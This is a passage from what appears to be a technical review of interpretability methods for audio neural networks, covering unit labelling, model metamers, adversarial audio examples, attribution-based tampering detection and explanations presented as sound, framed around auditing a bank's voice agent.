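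Yadav (2022), in *Interpreting Intermediate Feature Representations of Raw-Waveform Deep CNNs by Sonification*, tried to isolate the relevant part of each clip. Yadav passed a clip through a network that takes raw waveforms, set all but one channel in a layer to zero, and ran that channel backwards through the network's filters to get a new waveform. In a network trained on labelled sounds, the middle layers gave recognisable sounds, such as a dentist's drill, while layers 8 to 11 gave mostly high-frequency noise. A second network had the same architecture but learned without labels, by matching excerpts from the same recording. Its deep layers gave much clearer sounds, and one channel kept a rapper's lyrics but dropped the music behind them.

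Yadav points out that the noise could come from the method, since reconstruction gets harder further from the input. The second network's clearer sounds are evidence against this, although Yadav judged them by ear and from spectrograms, without a controlled listening test.

Even an intelligible sound isn't enough to show that a channel has learned to detect it. Early in training, some of Yadav's channels returned almost the whole spectrogram of the clip, including channels that later went dead. The backward pass also drops negative values, as Guided Backpropagation does, and that method failed Adebayo and colleagues' weight-randomization test on images. However, Yadav's results changed as the network learned, so they do depend on its weights.

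### Putting labels on units

Listening to clips for thousands of units takes a long time, so *AND* (Audio Network Dissection; Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) automates the work. An audio-language model describes every clip in ESC-50, the collection of environmental sounds that Paissan and colleagues used. A text model then summarises what the descriptions of a unit's top clips have in common, and does the same for the clips that excite the unit least. Software removes any point that appears in both summaries, such as "clear sound" when every recording in the collection is clean.

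Each unit in the final layer stands for one class, so the method can be tested there against known answers. A version that chooses from a list of class names correctly labelled all 50 units of the Audio Spectrogram Transformer. It correctly labelled 76% of the units in BEATs, another sound classifier, and 58% when only the last layer of BEATs had been trained on the task. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower figures to clips that the networks misclassified, which excite the wrong output units.

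Middle layers have no such correct answers to check the summaries against. Wu and colleagues rated the summaries for 120 units themselves, because an earlier trial with crowd workers had gone badly. The average rating was 3.49 out of 5. They judged whether each summary fitted the unit's top clips, but the method had written the summaries from top clips, so a good rating is weak evidence of how the unit responds to other sounds.

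Another test of the labels was to delete units. If the label "water drops" is right, removing the units that have it should harm recognition of water drops more than recognition of other sounds. In the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, removing about 2,800 units per class lowered the score for the named class by 10.73 on average and the scores for other classes by 6.83. Removing 3,000 random units lowered both by about 13.5. The labels therefore contained some information about what the units did, but removing the labelled units also harmed recognition of other sounds. In the version of BEATs with only its last layer trained on the task, the two drops differed by just 0.10.

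*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* builds labels from acoustic properties instead of sound sources. For instance, a clip is "bright" if the average frequency of its energy is in the top quarter of the training clips. A program then searches for a combination of labels, such as "bright and not rich", that fits the clips that strongly excite a unit but not those that barely excite it.

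The researchers then tested the labels in reverse, by finding new clips that matched a label and measuring whether they excited the unit. They counted a label as confirmed if at least half of the matching clips reached 60% of the unit's maximum activation. This confirmed the labels of 9 of 32 units in a music-genre classifier and 10 of 32 in an instrument classifier. Further statistical tests supported 7 of the 9 genre-classifier labels and 9 of the 10 instrument-classifier labels.

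This is a better kind of test than rating top clips, but the standard was low. The published percentages come from ten clips per unit, so if five excite a unit, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. One confirmed unit, labelled "loud and smooth", responded to 50% of matching clips and 30% of the others. The classifiers' input was also 57 summary measurements of each clip, including the ones behind the labels, so finding labels that fit was probably easier than it would be in a network that takes a waveform or spectrogram.

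### When a unit responds to several things

Suppose a unit in the bank's voice agent activates at 10 for sirens and 6 for hesitant speech. In a large collection of everyday sounds, its top 20 clips would all be sirens. An automatic labeller would call it a siren unit, raters would agree, and new siren clips would confirm the label. On the bank's calls, where sirens are rare, the unit would respond almost entirely to hesitant speech. An auditor could discover this by listening to clips that activate the unit moderately, or to the phone call clips that activate it most.

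A collection can also lack the most informative inputs, because the space of possible inputs is far larger than any dataset. Nguyen and colleagues make this point about images, and it applies equally to sound.

Wu and colleagues estimated how often a unit's top clips have little in common. They sorted the sentences in the clips' descriptions into 11 topics and called a unit uninterpretable if fewer than four of its top clips shared a topic. Uninterpretable units were less common in deeper layers of the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, but about equally common in every layer of the version of BEATs that kept its self-supervised weights.

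However, this count depends on what the descriptions mention. A unit that detects sudden onsets might have a dog bark, a door knock and a handclap among its top clips. If the descriptions named only these sources, they would omit the sudden onset, and the unit would seem to respond to unrelated things. For units that really do respond to several things, researchers try to separate the responses with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features.

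### Sounds that a network cannot tell apart

Top clips and gradient ascent are both ways to look for the sounds that excite a unit most. Model metamers instead show how much a sound can change while a network's internal response stays nearly the same. For example, a model that receives no phase cannot tell a click from a burst of hiss if both have the same frequency magnitudes in one window.

To make metamers for later stages, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, recorded the activations $A$ that a natural recording produced at one stage of a network. They then started from faint noise and adjusted its waveform so that its own activations, $A'$, came as close as possible to $A$, by minimising

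$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

The search took 24,000 steps, and the maximum step size halved after every 3,000. The formula has no term that favours sounding like speech or sounding different from the original. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network identified the same word in it as in the original and if, on three measures, the two sets of activations matched far better than those of randomly paired recordings.

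Each stage in these networks receives only the previous stage's output, so a metamer that closely matches the original sound at one stage continues to match it closely through to the final answer. Earlier stages don't have to match, so metamers made from later stages can differ more from the original.

A network trained only to recognise words might reasonably ignore the speaker's voice, so Feather and colleagues didn't require metamers to sound identical to the originals. But if a network ignored only differences that don't affect how people recognise words, people would recognise the word in every metamer.

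The experiment used two networks, CochCNN9 and CochResNet50. Both apply convolutional layers to a cochleagram, a representation based on the ear's own frequency analysis. Twenty online listeners heard two-second clips and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 options. On natural speech, they did about as well as people in an earlier laboratory experiment, who got 86% right. On metamers from late stages, which sound like noise, their accuracy fell close to chance (about 0.13%), although the networks still recognised the words.

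Adversarial training, which adds small changes designed to cause errors, made metamers easier to recognise in four of five comparisons when it altered the waveform, and helped more when it altered the cochleagram. Random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. But late-stage metamers remained harder to recognise than natural speech in every network. Among the adversarially trained networks, those that best resisted attacks did not clearly have the most recognisable metamers.

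Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Other image networks generally could not recognise late-stage metamers from a standard image network. Metamers from the standard CochResNet50 transferred somewhat better to other auditory networks, perhaps because all the auditory networks used the same cochleagram. Across 144 stages of the auditory networks, the metamers that other networks recognised best were largely those that people recognised best. Much of the mismatch with human hearing therefore seems to come from features specific to individual networks, as with the synthesised commands that Soomro and colleagues' second classifier rejected. The auditory evidence comes from 17 networks, all variants of the same two designs, so it may not extend to very different systems.

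One objection is that people might have quirks of their own, with each listener hearing words in some noises that nobody else could make out. Researchers can't rule this out, because making a person's metamers would require detailed access to that person's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that better training reduced the quirks in their networks, so a recognition system doesn't have to have so many. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many quirks people have.

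*Deep Sound Synthesis Matched to Brain Activity Recapitulates Preferential Responses* (*Journal of Neuroscience*, 2026) comes closer to a test on people. Researchers synthesised sounds from activity in the parts of the auditory cortex that prefer speech or music. The sounds were acoustically unlike natural speech and music, yet they produced similar responses in the cortex and in listeners' behaviour. They aren't strict metamers, because brain imaging cannot match the activity of every cell. But they show that people can respond to acoustically unnatural sounds as speech or music, so odd acoustics alone would not have made the networks' metamers unrecognisable.

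In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) also tried to remove the quirks, in their case from image metamers, by matching several networks at once and switching between them every ten steps. With four convolutional networks, even late-stage metamers were recognisable. With groups of transformers they were not, and some looked natural but still scored badly on recognition. The researchers judged the metamers using other networks and image-quality measures, so the results are only indirect evidence about human perception.

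### What metamers mean for explanations

Feather and colleagues deliberately used no prior in their main experiments. On images, they found that adding a smoothness prior made metamers easier to recognise, though still much harder than natural images. For audio, they say it is "not obvious what to use for a regularizer". A prior like Soomro and colleagues' decoder would probably have made the auditory metamers sound more like speech, but it would also have hidden the mismatch the experiment was designed to measure.

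When a network treats a sound as speech but people hear noise, the network ignores differences that matter to people. Some explanations of the network can still be accurate, such as a saliency map for a real recording of "yes", even if the network would also accept a certain hiss as "yes". Feather and colleagues note that similar networks often agree with people about natural sounds. Making one of these metamers took thousands of steps guided by the network's weights, so noise from a caller's television is very unlikely to match one by accident.

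Metamers are a bigger problem for labels on units. Suppose every top clip for a late unit in a voice agent contains the word "yes". The label "yes" may describe how the unit behaves on ordinary calls. But if the agent resembles Feather and colleagues' networks, the unit would respond almost the same way to some noises that nobody would hear as "yes". A search through real recordings would be very unlikely to find these noises, so an auditor can't rely on the label much when considering sounds designed to fool the agent.

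Recognisable metamers wouldn't prove that a network processes sound as people do. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that only copied its input would pass their test, even though it couldn't recognise words.

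## What inaudible changes to sound reveal about audio models

A metamer can sound like noise to people while a network responds to it as speech. Conversely, a model can produce different outputs for two recordings that sound the same to people. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly shown that changes listeners barely notice, or don't notice at all, can alter a speech recogniser's transcript. They call a recording altered to cause such an error an adversarial example.

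These recordings make explanations hard to check. The two obvious checks are to look at the spectrogram and to listen to the highlighted excerpt. If the model's answer depends on sound that people can't hear, both checks may miss this.

### What listeners notice

How inaudible the changes seem depends on what researchers ask listeners to do. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) asked people to write down what they heard, and found no significant difference between transcripts of the original and altered speech. People could therefore still understand the original words, but they might have heard added noise.

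Altered audio is harder to mistake for clean audio when listeners can compare the two directly. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), listeners preferred the clean recording to the altered one 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also got better at telling the two apart as the test went on. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners judged original recordings to be clean 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the versions with the least audible changes. They often noticed something wrong with those versions but correctly identified none of the hidden words.

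*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), which tested models that clean up noisy speech, provides the best evidence for changes that people can't hear. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers with high-quality equipment compared 12 pairs of clean and altered clips, and on average they did not tell them apart significantly better than chance. The altered clips were reasonably intelligible, but the models' output from them was not. The listening test was small, and according to the paper, a less conservative statistical analysis might have found that listeners could hear a difference.

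Altered audio also affects newer systems. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) alters speech to protect people's privacy from commercial speech recognisers and those built on language models. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) covers the software that turns speech into audio tokens. Listeners rated the quality of its altered recordings 3.01 on average, just above the paper's threshold for acceptable quality, and true imperceptibility was explicitly not a goal. "Inaudible" is too strong a word for many of these results.

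Transcription tests can also underestimate what people hear. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, used garbled commands of a kind that an older recogniser understood but no listener in an earlier study had transcribed. When choosing between two answers, listeners did better than the 50% expected from guessing. They told a command from the same clip played backwards 71% of the time, picked the missing last word of a familiar phrase 68% of the time, and solved spoken sums 65% of the time. These commands were plainly audible noise, so the percentages don't apply to subtler changes, but the 2018 transcription test can underestimate what listeners hear in the same way.

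### Small numbers and small sounds

A change to a recording can be numerically large and still be inaudible. Researchers who alter photographs often limit how far each pixel's value can move, because they assume small numerical changes are hard to see, but this kind of limit works poorly for sound. If a recording sampled at 16 kHz is delayed by one sample, nobody will hear the difference, yet the delay is a quarter of a cycle for a 4,000 Hz tone. Subtracting the delayed tone from the original leaves a tone with about 1.4 times the amplitude of the original and twice its energy, so a signal-to-noise ratio would count the inaudible change as noise stronger than the signal.

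Conversely, a faint click in a pause between words may be obvious even though it adds almost no energy to the recording. A loud vowel could hide the same click through auditory masking.

The size of the change in the model's input is a third quantity. In a log-mel spectrogram, raising a nearly silent cell's energy from 0.00000001 to 0.000001 changes the input as much as raising a louder cell's from 0.01 to 1, unless the software sets a minimum level. The first change may still be far too quiet to hear.

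*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the numerical size of a change poorly predicts how audible it is. Two hundred volunteers rated the similarity of 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips. The rank correlation between these ratings and signal-to-noise ratio was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best existing measure reached 0.35 on the ratings, and 0.44 when listeners instead chose which of two altered clips was closer to the original. A model the researchers built to predict perceived similarity reached 0.65 on those choices.

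The figure for signal-to-noise ratio is low partly because the changes tested included changes of speed and pitch. Small and large changes of speed both misalign the samples with the original, so signal-to-noise ratio can hardly distinguish them. It would probably do better on added noise alone.

### Inaudible parts of ordinary speech

All the altered recordings above were made to cause errors. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) tested whether a recogniser also uses inaudible sound in ordinary speech. They stripped 333 recorded sentences of the parts that a standard model of hearing classes as inaudible. The word error rate of Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit, rose from 5.90% to 8.74%.

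Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that Kaldi relies heavily on sound people can't hear. But removing parts of a spectrogram also creates an unfamiliar input, a problem shared by deletion tests of saliency maps. A recogniser trained and tested on filtered speech had an error rate of 6.50%, only 0.6 points worse than the original system on normal speech. In a test set of about 42 minutes, that gap is a few dozen words at an ordinary speaking rate. The inaudible parts therefore contain little that is needed to recognise speech. Kaldi may have learned to depend on them, or the unfamiliar gaps may have caused the errors. Either way, if the hearing model is right, a change that listeners wouldn't notice increased Kaldi's errors by almost half.

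Limiting a recogniser to audible sound doesn't fully align it with human hearing. With the inaudible parts removed, altered recordings still fooled the retrained system in all 50 test cases, although they contained about 5 decibels more noise on average than those that fooled Kaldi. The paper's headline figure of 24 decibels comes from a much harsher filter, under which only two of the 50 attempts succeeded. A listening test with 355 people confirmed that fooling the retrained systems required more noticeable changes, but the recogniser still treated the audible noise as words.

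### Altered recordings as known answers

Adversarial examples can also help test explanations. If two recordings differ only by a known change and the model produces different outputs for them, that change caused the difference in output, and a good explanation should identify it.

In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) tried this with LIME on a network that detects singing in short music excerpts. LIME divided each spectrogram into 20 rectangles. The researchers first made visible changes, drawing shapes on spectrograms of music without singing until the network detected singing. In the examples they show, LIME correctly highlighted the drawings.

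LIME did much worse on subtle changes. Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) extended the study in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*. They applied only the parts of the change inside LIME's three highest-ranked rectangles to the original excerpt, then checked whether the detector's answer still switched. It did for 41% of the excerpts that the full change had switched to "singing" and for 32% of those it had switched to "no singing". Choosing the rectangles where the change was largest worked better than following LIME's ranking for almost any number of rectangles, but it requires the unaltered original, which an auditor wouldn't have.

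The researchers also ran an easier test, in which the change affected a single rectangle and was enough to switch the model's answer. LIME ranked the right rectangle first in fewer than half of 52 excerpts. The test is still demanding, since a random choice would be right 5% of the time, but an auditor would need a much higher success rate than LIME's to rely on one explanation.

LIME's fidelity score measures how well its simple linear model matches the detector's outputs. Praher and colleagues found that the scores for right and wrong explanations overlapped so much that a user couldn't tell from the score whether an explanation was right.

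In these tests, however, LIME could fail even if it explained the detector's output correctly. The detector in the 2021 study labeled a recording "singing" when its output passed 0.51. Suppose a guitar raises the output to 0.45 and the subtle change adds another 0.10. Most of the 0.55 comes from the guitar, but the change is what switched the label. LIME hides whole rectangles containing both the music and the change, so it mostly explains the output and not the switch. An auditor investigating a suspicious transfer needs to explain the switch, which requires a second recording to compare with the first.

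Hoedt and colleagues also tested 13 explanation methods on five image classifiers. The methods generally did at least as well on photographs as the largest-change rule, whereas LIME did worse than the rule on sound. This suggests that explanations transfer badly from images to audio, but the inputs were also divided differently. The photographs had segments that followed the contours of the picture, while the sound was divided into plain rectangles. When the photographs were divided into rectangles too, the success rate of LIME's top three segments on one image network, ResNet-50, fell from 45% to 18%, so the rectangles may explain some of LIME's poor results on sound. The study also used only one audio model and tested no gradient methods on sound.

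### Using attributions to detect tampering

Tampering with a recording might leave a recognisable pattern in an attribution map if it changes what the model responds to. Markert, Parracone and colleagues (2022) explored this idea with the speech recogniser DeepSpeech in *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition*. They applied gradient saliency, layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP to 360 ordinary recordings, and also examined altered ones.

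The three methods disagreed even on ordinary speech. DeepSpeech receives 26 numbers per frame called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which describe the shape of the spectrum, from its broad outline (the lowest coefficients) to its fine detail (the highest). Gradient saliency gave the most weight to the lowest and some of the highest coefficients, while layer-wise relevance propagation gave the most to the lowest ten. SHAP spread the weight evenly over all 26 but separated frames with letters from frames with only spaces. Part of that separation may come from SHAP's baseline, which the researchers built only from frames with letters.

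These maps are also easy to misread because they look like spectrograms but their rows aren't frequency bands. Even the paper's caption describes the gradient map as highlighting "low and high frequencies".

Markert and colleagues prefer layer-wise relevance propagation because it is fast and detailed, but neither quality is evidence that it is faithful. They acknowledge that they had no correct answers to compare the maps with.

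Altered recordings produced larger attribution scores than ordinary ones, especially for the highest coefficients in the gradient-based maps. With SHAP, the difference appeared mainly in the first few frames. The researchers think this is because the ordinary recordings began with silence, while the tampering affected the whole recording. They propose using such differences to detect tampered input.

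The proposed detector could still work despite the disagreement between methods, because it only needs maps that differ consistently between tampered and ordinary recordings, even if those maps aren't faithful. But the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and a simple check for noise in the opening silence might work as well as SHAP. Many real phone calls also start with background noise. Eisenhofer and colleagues also caution that most proposed defences against adversarial examples failed once attackers knew how they worked.

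Tampering can also alter the saliency maps themselves. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) found in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* that the maps of audio deepfake detectors can change substantially while the detectors' predictions stay the same.

### Whether worst cases matter

One could object that these results reveal little about ordinary calls. Researchers design adversarial examples to find a model's weakest points, often with full access to its weights and by feeding the files directly to the model. Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that their tests favoured the attacker in both ways. Background noise is very unlikely to produce an adversarial example by accident, just as it is very unlikely to produce a metamer. A map that fails on such recordings could still be right about nearly every call the bank receives.

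This is a good argument when nobody gains from misleading the auditor. If the bank only wants to know why its voice agent mishears some accents, tests on ordinary calls are more relevant than tests on adversarial examples. Even then, the Kaldi result shows that inaudible parts of ordinary speech can affect a model.

Even if explanations rarely mislead by chance, people have reasons to mislead an audit of an agent that moves money. A thief controls the sound that reaches the agent, and a company selling the agent controls the model and may choose which explanations to show. Praher and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration, outside audio, in which a racially biased model kept making biased predictions while its explanations made it appear to ignore sensitive attributes.

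For a disputed call, an auditor could remove the inaudible parts of the recording, as Eisenhofer and colleagues did, and run the agent again. If the agent no longer moved the money, the audible "yes" might not have been enough on its own, although the filtering could also have disrupted the agent. If the agent still moved the money, the inaudible parts probably weren't necessary for the transfer. The test would not rule out the influence of faint noise that a listener could hear but would ignore.

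## Explanations presented as sound, and how listeners judge them

An auditor who can't read a spectrogram might prefer to hear the explanation. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* notes that many explanations of audio models are still pictures or numbers, but several methods now return audio.

People use the word "sonification" for three things. The first is playing back the part of a recording that affected the model's output, which is a listenable explanation. The second is playing sounds that activate one of the model's units, as Yadav's reconstructions do. The third is turning the scores themselves into sound, such as by playing a higher tone for a higher score. Playback and mapped tones are both meant to explain a single output. For the bank's call, the auditor might hear the caller's "yes" with the television turned down if the method is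 playback, or a tone that rises in pitch when the caller says "yes" if the method is a mapped tone.

The simplest kind of playback filters the audio with an existing saliency map. *Explainable Acoustic Scene Classification* (Bicer, Götz and colleagues, 2022) does this with Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Any fault in the map carries over into the sound, and Guided Backpropagation failed the weight-randomization test on images.

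### Playing back separated sources

*audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) adapts LIME to music by using sound sources instead of rectangles of the spectrogram. Separation software splits a song into estimated tracks, such as vocals, drums, bass and piano, and the method cuts each track into time segments. It scores these segments as LIME scores regions of an image, by running the music tagger on mixtures that leave some of them out. The listener hears the highest-scoring segments.

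Suppose a tagger's score for "rock" is 0.1 without drums or guitar, 0.4 with drums alone, 0.3 with guitar alone and 0.6 with both. LIME's linear model then gives the drums a weight of 0.3 and the guitar a weight of 0.2.

audioLIME avoids cutting holes in the sound and works for taggers that take a waveform. On 100 songs, two taggers kept their original tag more often when given audioLIME's top components than when given SLIME's top blocks of time and frequency. Haunschmid and colleagues ran no listening study, but they describe two examples in which the explanation for "female vocalist" was a woman singing and the one for "rock" was drums and distorted guitar. They conclude that the tagger had learned the right concepts. Two chosen examples can't show that, partly because audioLIME plays a whole vocal or instrument track even if the tagger used only a narrow frequency band of it.

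The method also depends on the separation software, which handles few types of source and can introduce artefacts. If some of the singing leaks into the drum track, the explanation attributes some of the voice's effect to the drums. Software that separates vocals from instruments wouldn't separate a caller from a television voice, since both are speech.

### Playing back learned patterns

Listen to Interpret, the method by Parekh and colleagues, learns its own components through non-negative matrix factorisation. This technique approximates a spectrogram $\mathbf X$ as the product of two tables with no negative entries:

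$$\mathbf X\approx\mathbf W\mathbf H$$

Each column of $\mathbf W$ is a spectral pattern, such as a stack of harmonics, and the matching row of $\mathbf H$ gives that pattern's strength at each moment. Patterns can only add to one another, so they tend to resemble parts of sounds. The researchers learned a dictionary of 100 patterns from ESC-50.

They then trained a second network to read the classifier's hidden layers and estimate $\mathbf H$ for a new clip. Its estimate has to rebuild the clip from the dictionary. It also has to reproduce the classifier's output through one simple layer, which combines each pattern's strength over time, $z_k$, with a weight for each class, $\theta_{c,k}$. The relevance of pattern $k$ to class $c$ is

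$$r_k=\frac{z_k\,\theta_{c,k}}{\max_l|z_l\,\theta_{c,l}|}$$

Suppose three patterns have strengths of 2, 1 and 4, and their weights for "dog" are 0.5, 0.6 and −0.1. Their relevances are 1.0, 0.6 and −0.4, so a threshold of 0.1 keeps the first two. In a cell where the patterns contribute 3, 1 and 4 units, the method keeps (3 + 1)/8, or half, of the cell's magnitude. It does this for every cell, then uses the original recording's phase to turn the result into sound.

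In this example, the listener never hears the strongest pattern because it counted against "dog". Playback has no obvious way to present negative evidence. If the caller had said "wait" before "yes", and "wait" had made the transfer less likely, this kind of explanation would leave out "wait".

The relevance scores also describe the second network's simple layer, whose top answer matched the classifier's for only 65.7% of ESC-50 clips. For the rest, the explanation comes from a layer that gave a different answer. Removing the selected patterns lowered the classifier's probability for its chosen class by a median of 0.113, versus less than 0.0001 for removing random patterns. The method evidently finds something the classifier uses, though the effect is small.

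*Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the second network makes the final prediction, so the relevance scores describe the layer that produces that prediction. This works well for developers building a new classifier, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a finished one.

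### Making the explanation in the waveform

Reusing the recording's phase causes audible errors when sounds overlap. Suppose the caller's component in one cell has size 1.0, and the television's has size 0.8 and is a quarter of a cycle out of phase with it. The mixture's phase is then about 39 degrees from the caller's. Even a perfect estimate of the caller's magnitude would be paired with the wrong phase, and the error would vary from cell to cell. This error doesn't affect a classifier that receives only magnitudes, but a listener may hear it as distortion.

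*LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) extends L-MAC so that listeners hear exactly the waveform the classifier scored, which they don't with L-MAC. It adds SepFormer, a source-separation network whose encoder turns the waveform into a learned representation, $H_e$. L-MAC's decoder turns the classifier's internal activations into a matching representation, $H_d$. The method computes a mask from the blend $\alpha H_d+(1-\alpha)H_e$, applies it to $H_e$, and converts the result into a waveform, which the classifier scores during training.

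At $\alpha=0.75$, the classifier kept its predicted class for 91% of the explanations on ESC-50, compared with 42% for L-MAC. The advantage was smaller on mixtures of two clips (87% against 81%) and disappeared with white noise (83% against 86%).

At $\alpha=0$, the mask depends only on the recording once training is over, not on the classifier's activations. The classifier still predicted the same class for 86% of explanations, and removing the explained sound lowered its score by 0.42, the same drop as in the other versions. A separator can apparently learn which sounds a classifier usually relies on. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that an explanation is based on what the classifier computed for a particular clip.

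### Explaining classes described in words

Some classifiers have no fixed list of classes. CLAP, for example, converts recordings and written descriptions into vectors and picks the description whose vector is most similar to the recording's. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues, 2024) introduced LMAC-ZS to explain such choices. Its decoder receives the description and the audio encoder's activations, so the same recording can produce one explanation for "cat" and another for "baby crying".

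Let $t_i$ be the vector for description $i$, $X_j$ a recording, $h_j$ the encoder's activations for it, and $C_{i,j}$ the similarity between the two. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\big|C_{i,j}-t_i^\top f\big(M(t_i,h_j)\odot X_j\big)\big|+\lambda_1\lVert M\rVert_1+\lambda_2D$$

where $f$ is the audio encoder and $M$ is the mask. The first term asks the kept sound to be as similar to the description as the full recording was. The second favours small masks. The third, $D$, compares the sounds kept for different descriptions of one recording, and asks them to differ about as much as the descriptions do.

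The term $D$ could make explanations less faithful. In the earlier example of a door and footsteps, an audio-language model's answer about the door depended mostly on the footsteps. A faithful explanation for "door" would play footsteps, much like the explanation for "footsteps". $D$ would push these explanations apart because the two descriptions differ. Paissan and colleagues show examples in which the masks suit the descriptions, but $D$ encourages that result whether or not CLAP relies on the sounds described.

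### What listeners rated

Parekh and colleagues asked 15 people to compare Listen to Interpret with SLIME on street recordings from New York. Each person heard ten clips, saw the classifier's predicted class for each, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the explanations matched the part of the recording that belonged to that class. Listeners rated Listen to Interpret higher for music, dogs and alert signals, and SLIME higher for machinery impacts, with no clear winner for the other classes. Only the result for music was strong (p < 0.005).

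The researchers used only clips in which the predicted sound was present and audible, so a participant could give good ratings by listening for the dog and ignoring the classifier. The question also favours explanations that play the whole bark. Parekh and colleagues point out that a classifier may use only part of a sound, so a faithful explanation that played just the start of the bark could get a low rating. They say that understandability and faithfulness need separate tests.

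Mancini and colleagues had 19 people rate nine samples from 1 to 100. LMAC-TD scored higher than both L-MAC and Listen to Interpret when it used the classifier's activations, and about the same as L-MAC when it didn't. As in L-MAC's user study, a single score covered both the match with the predicted class and the audio quality, so a cleaner recording could score higher on quality alone.

Verbal explanations raise the same problem. In *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) had an audio-language model describe what was wrong with partly faked recordings. In most versions, the model also received evidence from attribution methods applied to deepfake detectors. Twenty annotators, who knew that every recording contained fake speech, rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 and picked a favourite for each of five recordings. The researchers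 separately compared the times given in the descriptions with the known positions of the fake speech.

| Evidence given to the language model | Correctness rating | Specificity rating | Times chosen as favourite, out of 5 | Named time lay entirely within fake speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recording only | 3.15 | 1.90 | 0.35 | 4.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.60 | 3.45 | 0.70 | 48.2% |
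| Gradient saliency | 3.75 | 3.30 | 0.75 | 48.9% |
| LIME | 3.35 | 3.50 | 0.65 | 81.1% |
| All methods, one detector | 3.90 | 3.55 | 1.05 | 49.2% |
| All methods, three detectors | 3.85 | 4.30 | 1.50 | 29.5% |

Annotators most often preferred the descriptions based on three detectors and also found them the most specific. Yet among the versions that used attribution evidence, these did worst at locating the fake speech. LIME's 81.1% overstates its accuracy, because its time spans were often very narrow and a short span fits inside the fake speech more easily. But of all six versions, the three-detector one also overlapped least with the fake speech. Specific details seem to have made the descriptions convincing even when the times were wrong.

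Li and colleagues also told the language model to prioritize the recording and treat the attribution evidence as support. The resulting text may describe real flaws in a recording without explaining why any detector classified it as fake.

### Predicting the model's answer

None of these rating studies asked people to predict what the model would do. Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, came closer. They recruited 175 people online and excluded 14 who never played the clips. The rest listened to actors' voices and chose among eight emotions. To help them choose, they were given an explanation of an emotion classifier but not its prediction, which the researchers hid because people in a pilot study tended to copy it.

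One group got no explanation. A second saw a colour bar marking the important moments, and a third could play comparison clips of voices expressing other emotions. A fourth got the clips and written cues about how the voices differed, such as in pitch or loudness. A fifth got the colour bar, the clips and the cues.

Comparison clips with written cues significantly raised people's confidence in the correct emotion. The clips alone had a weaker effect that didn't meet the study's strict threshold for significance. Neither the colour bar nor the full set of explanations helped, although participants rated the full set as more helpful than no explanation. This is direct evidence that people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their answers.

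This result is also some of the best evidence for presenting explanations as sound, but it doesn't show that people understood the classifier. The classifier predicted the correct emotion in these trials, so anyone who recognised an angry voice could give the classifier's answer. Hearing other angry and sad voices could help people recognise the emotion, regardless of what the classifier had learned. A better test would include clips the classifier got wrong and ask people which wrong answer it gave.

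### Turning scores into tones

Schuller, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) make the general case for explanations in sound in *Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Sound can attract attention and reach people who are looking elsewhere, such as surgeons or drivers, as well as people with impaired vision. It also suits data that change over time. They also claim that people take in large amounts of information better by ear than by eye, but present no experiment to support this. They acknowledge that nobody had yet established how to compare a sonified explanation with a visual one.

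*Open Your Ears and Take a Look* (Enge, Elmquist and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on displays that combine sound with graphics. It reports that people are very good at hearing patterns in time and can follow at least three streams of sound at once. It also cites a 1997 experiment in which people read auditory scatter plots about as well as visual ones. In the auditory plots, the time and pitch of each note replaced a point's horizontal and vertical position.

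A saliency map is much denser than a scatter plot. With a frame every 10 ms, playing one tone per frame at normal speed would produce about 100 tones a second, which would blur into a buzz. Slowing playback tenfold would make the tones easier to separate, but each second of audio would take ten seconds to hear. Each tone would still have to represent all the frequency bands in its frame.

Pitch and loudness also affect each other. Enge and colleagues list such interactions between properties of a sound as an open problem. If a designer uses pitch for frequency and loudness for the score, a low tone will seem quieter than a mid-range tone with the same score, because people hear low frequencies less well. A loud tone could also mask a quieter one.

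Mapping works better for following a few quantities over time. *SonOpt* (Asonitis, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2022) turns the progress of an optimisation algorithm into sound. Smooth sets of solutions produce tones close to a pure sine wave, and sets with gaps sound harsher. The paper cites an experiment in which people monitored a process in the background significantly better with continuous sound and visual cues together. A similar tone could warn a bank employee watching several voice agents that one was relying heavily on background noise. But someone reviewing a phone call has to listen to the call, and a tone played over it could mask the speech.

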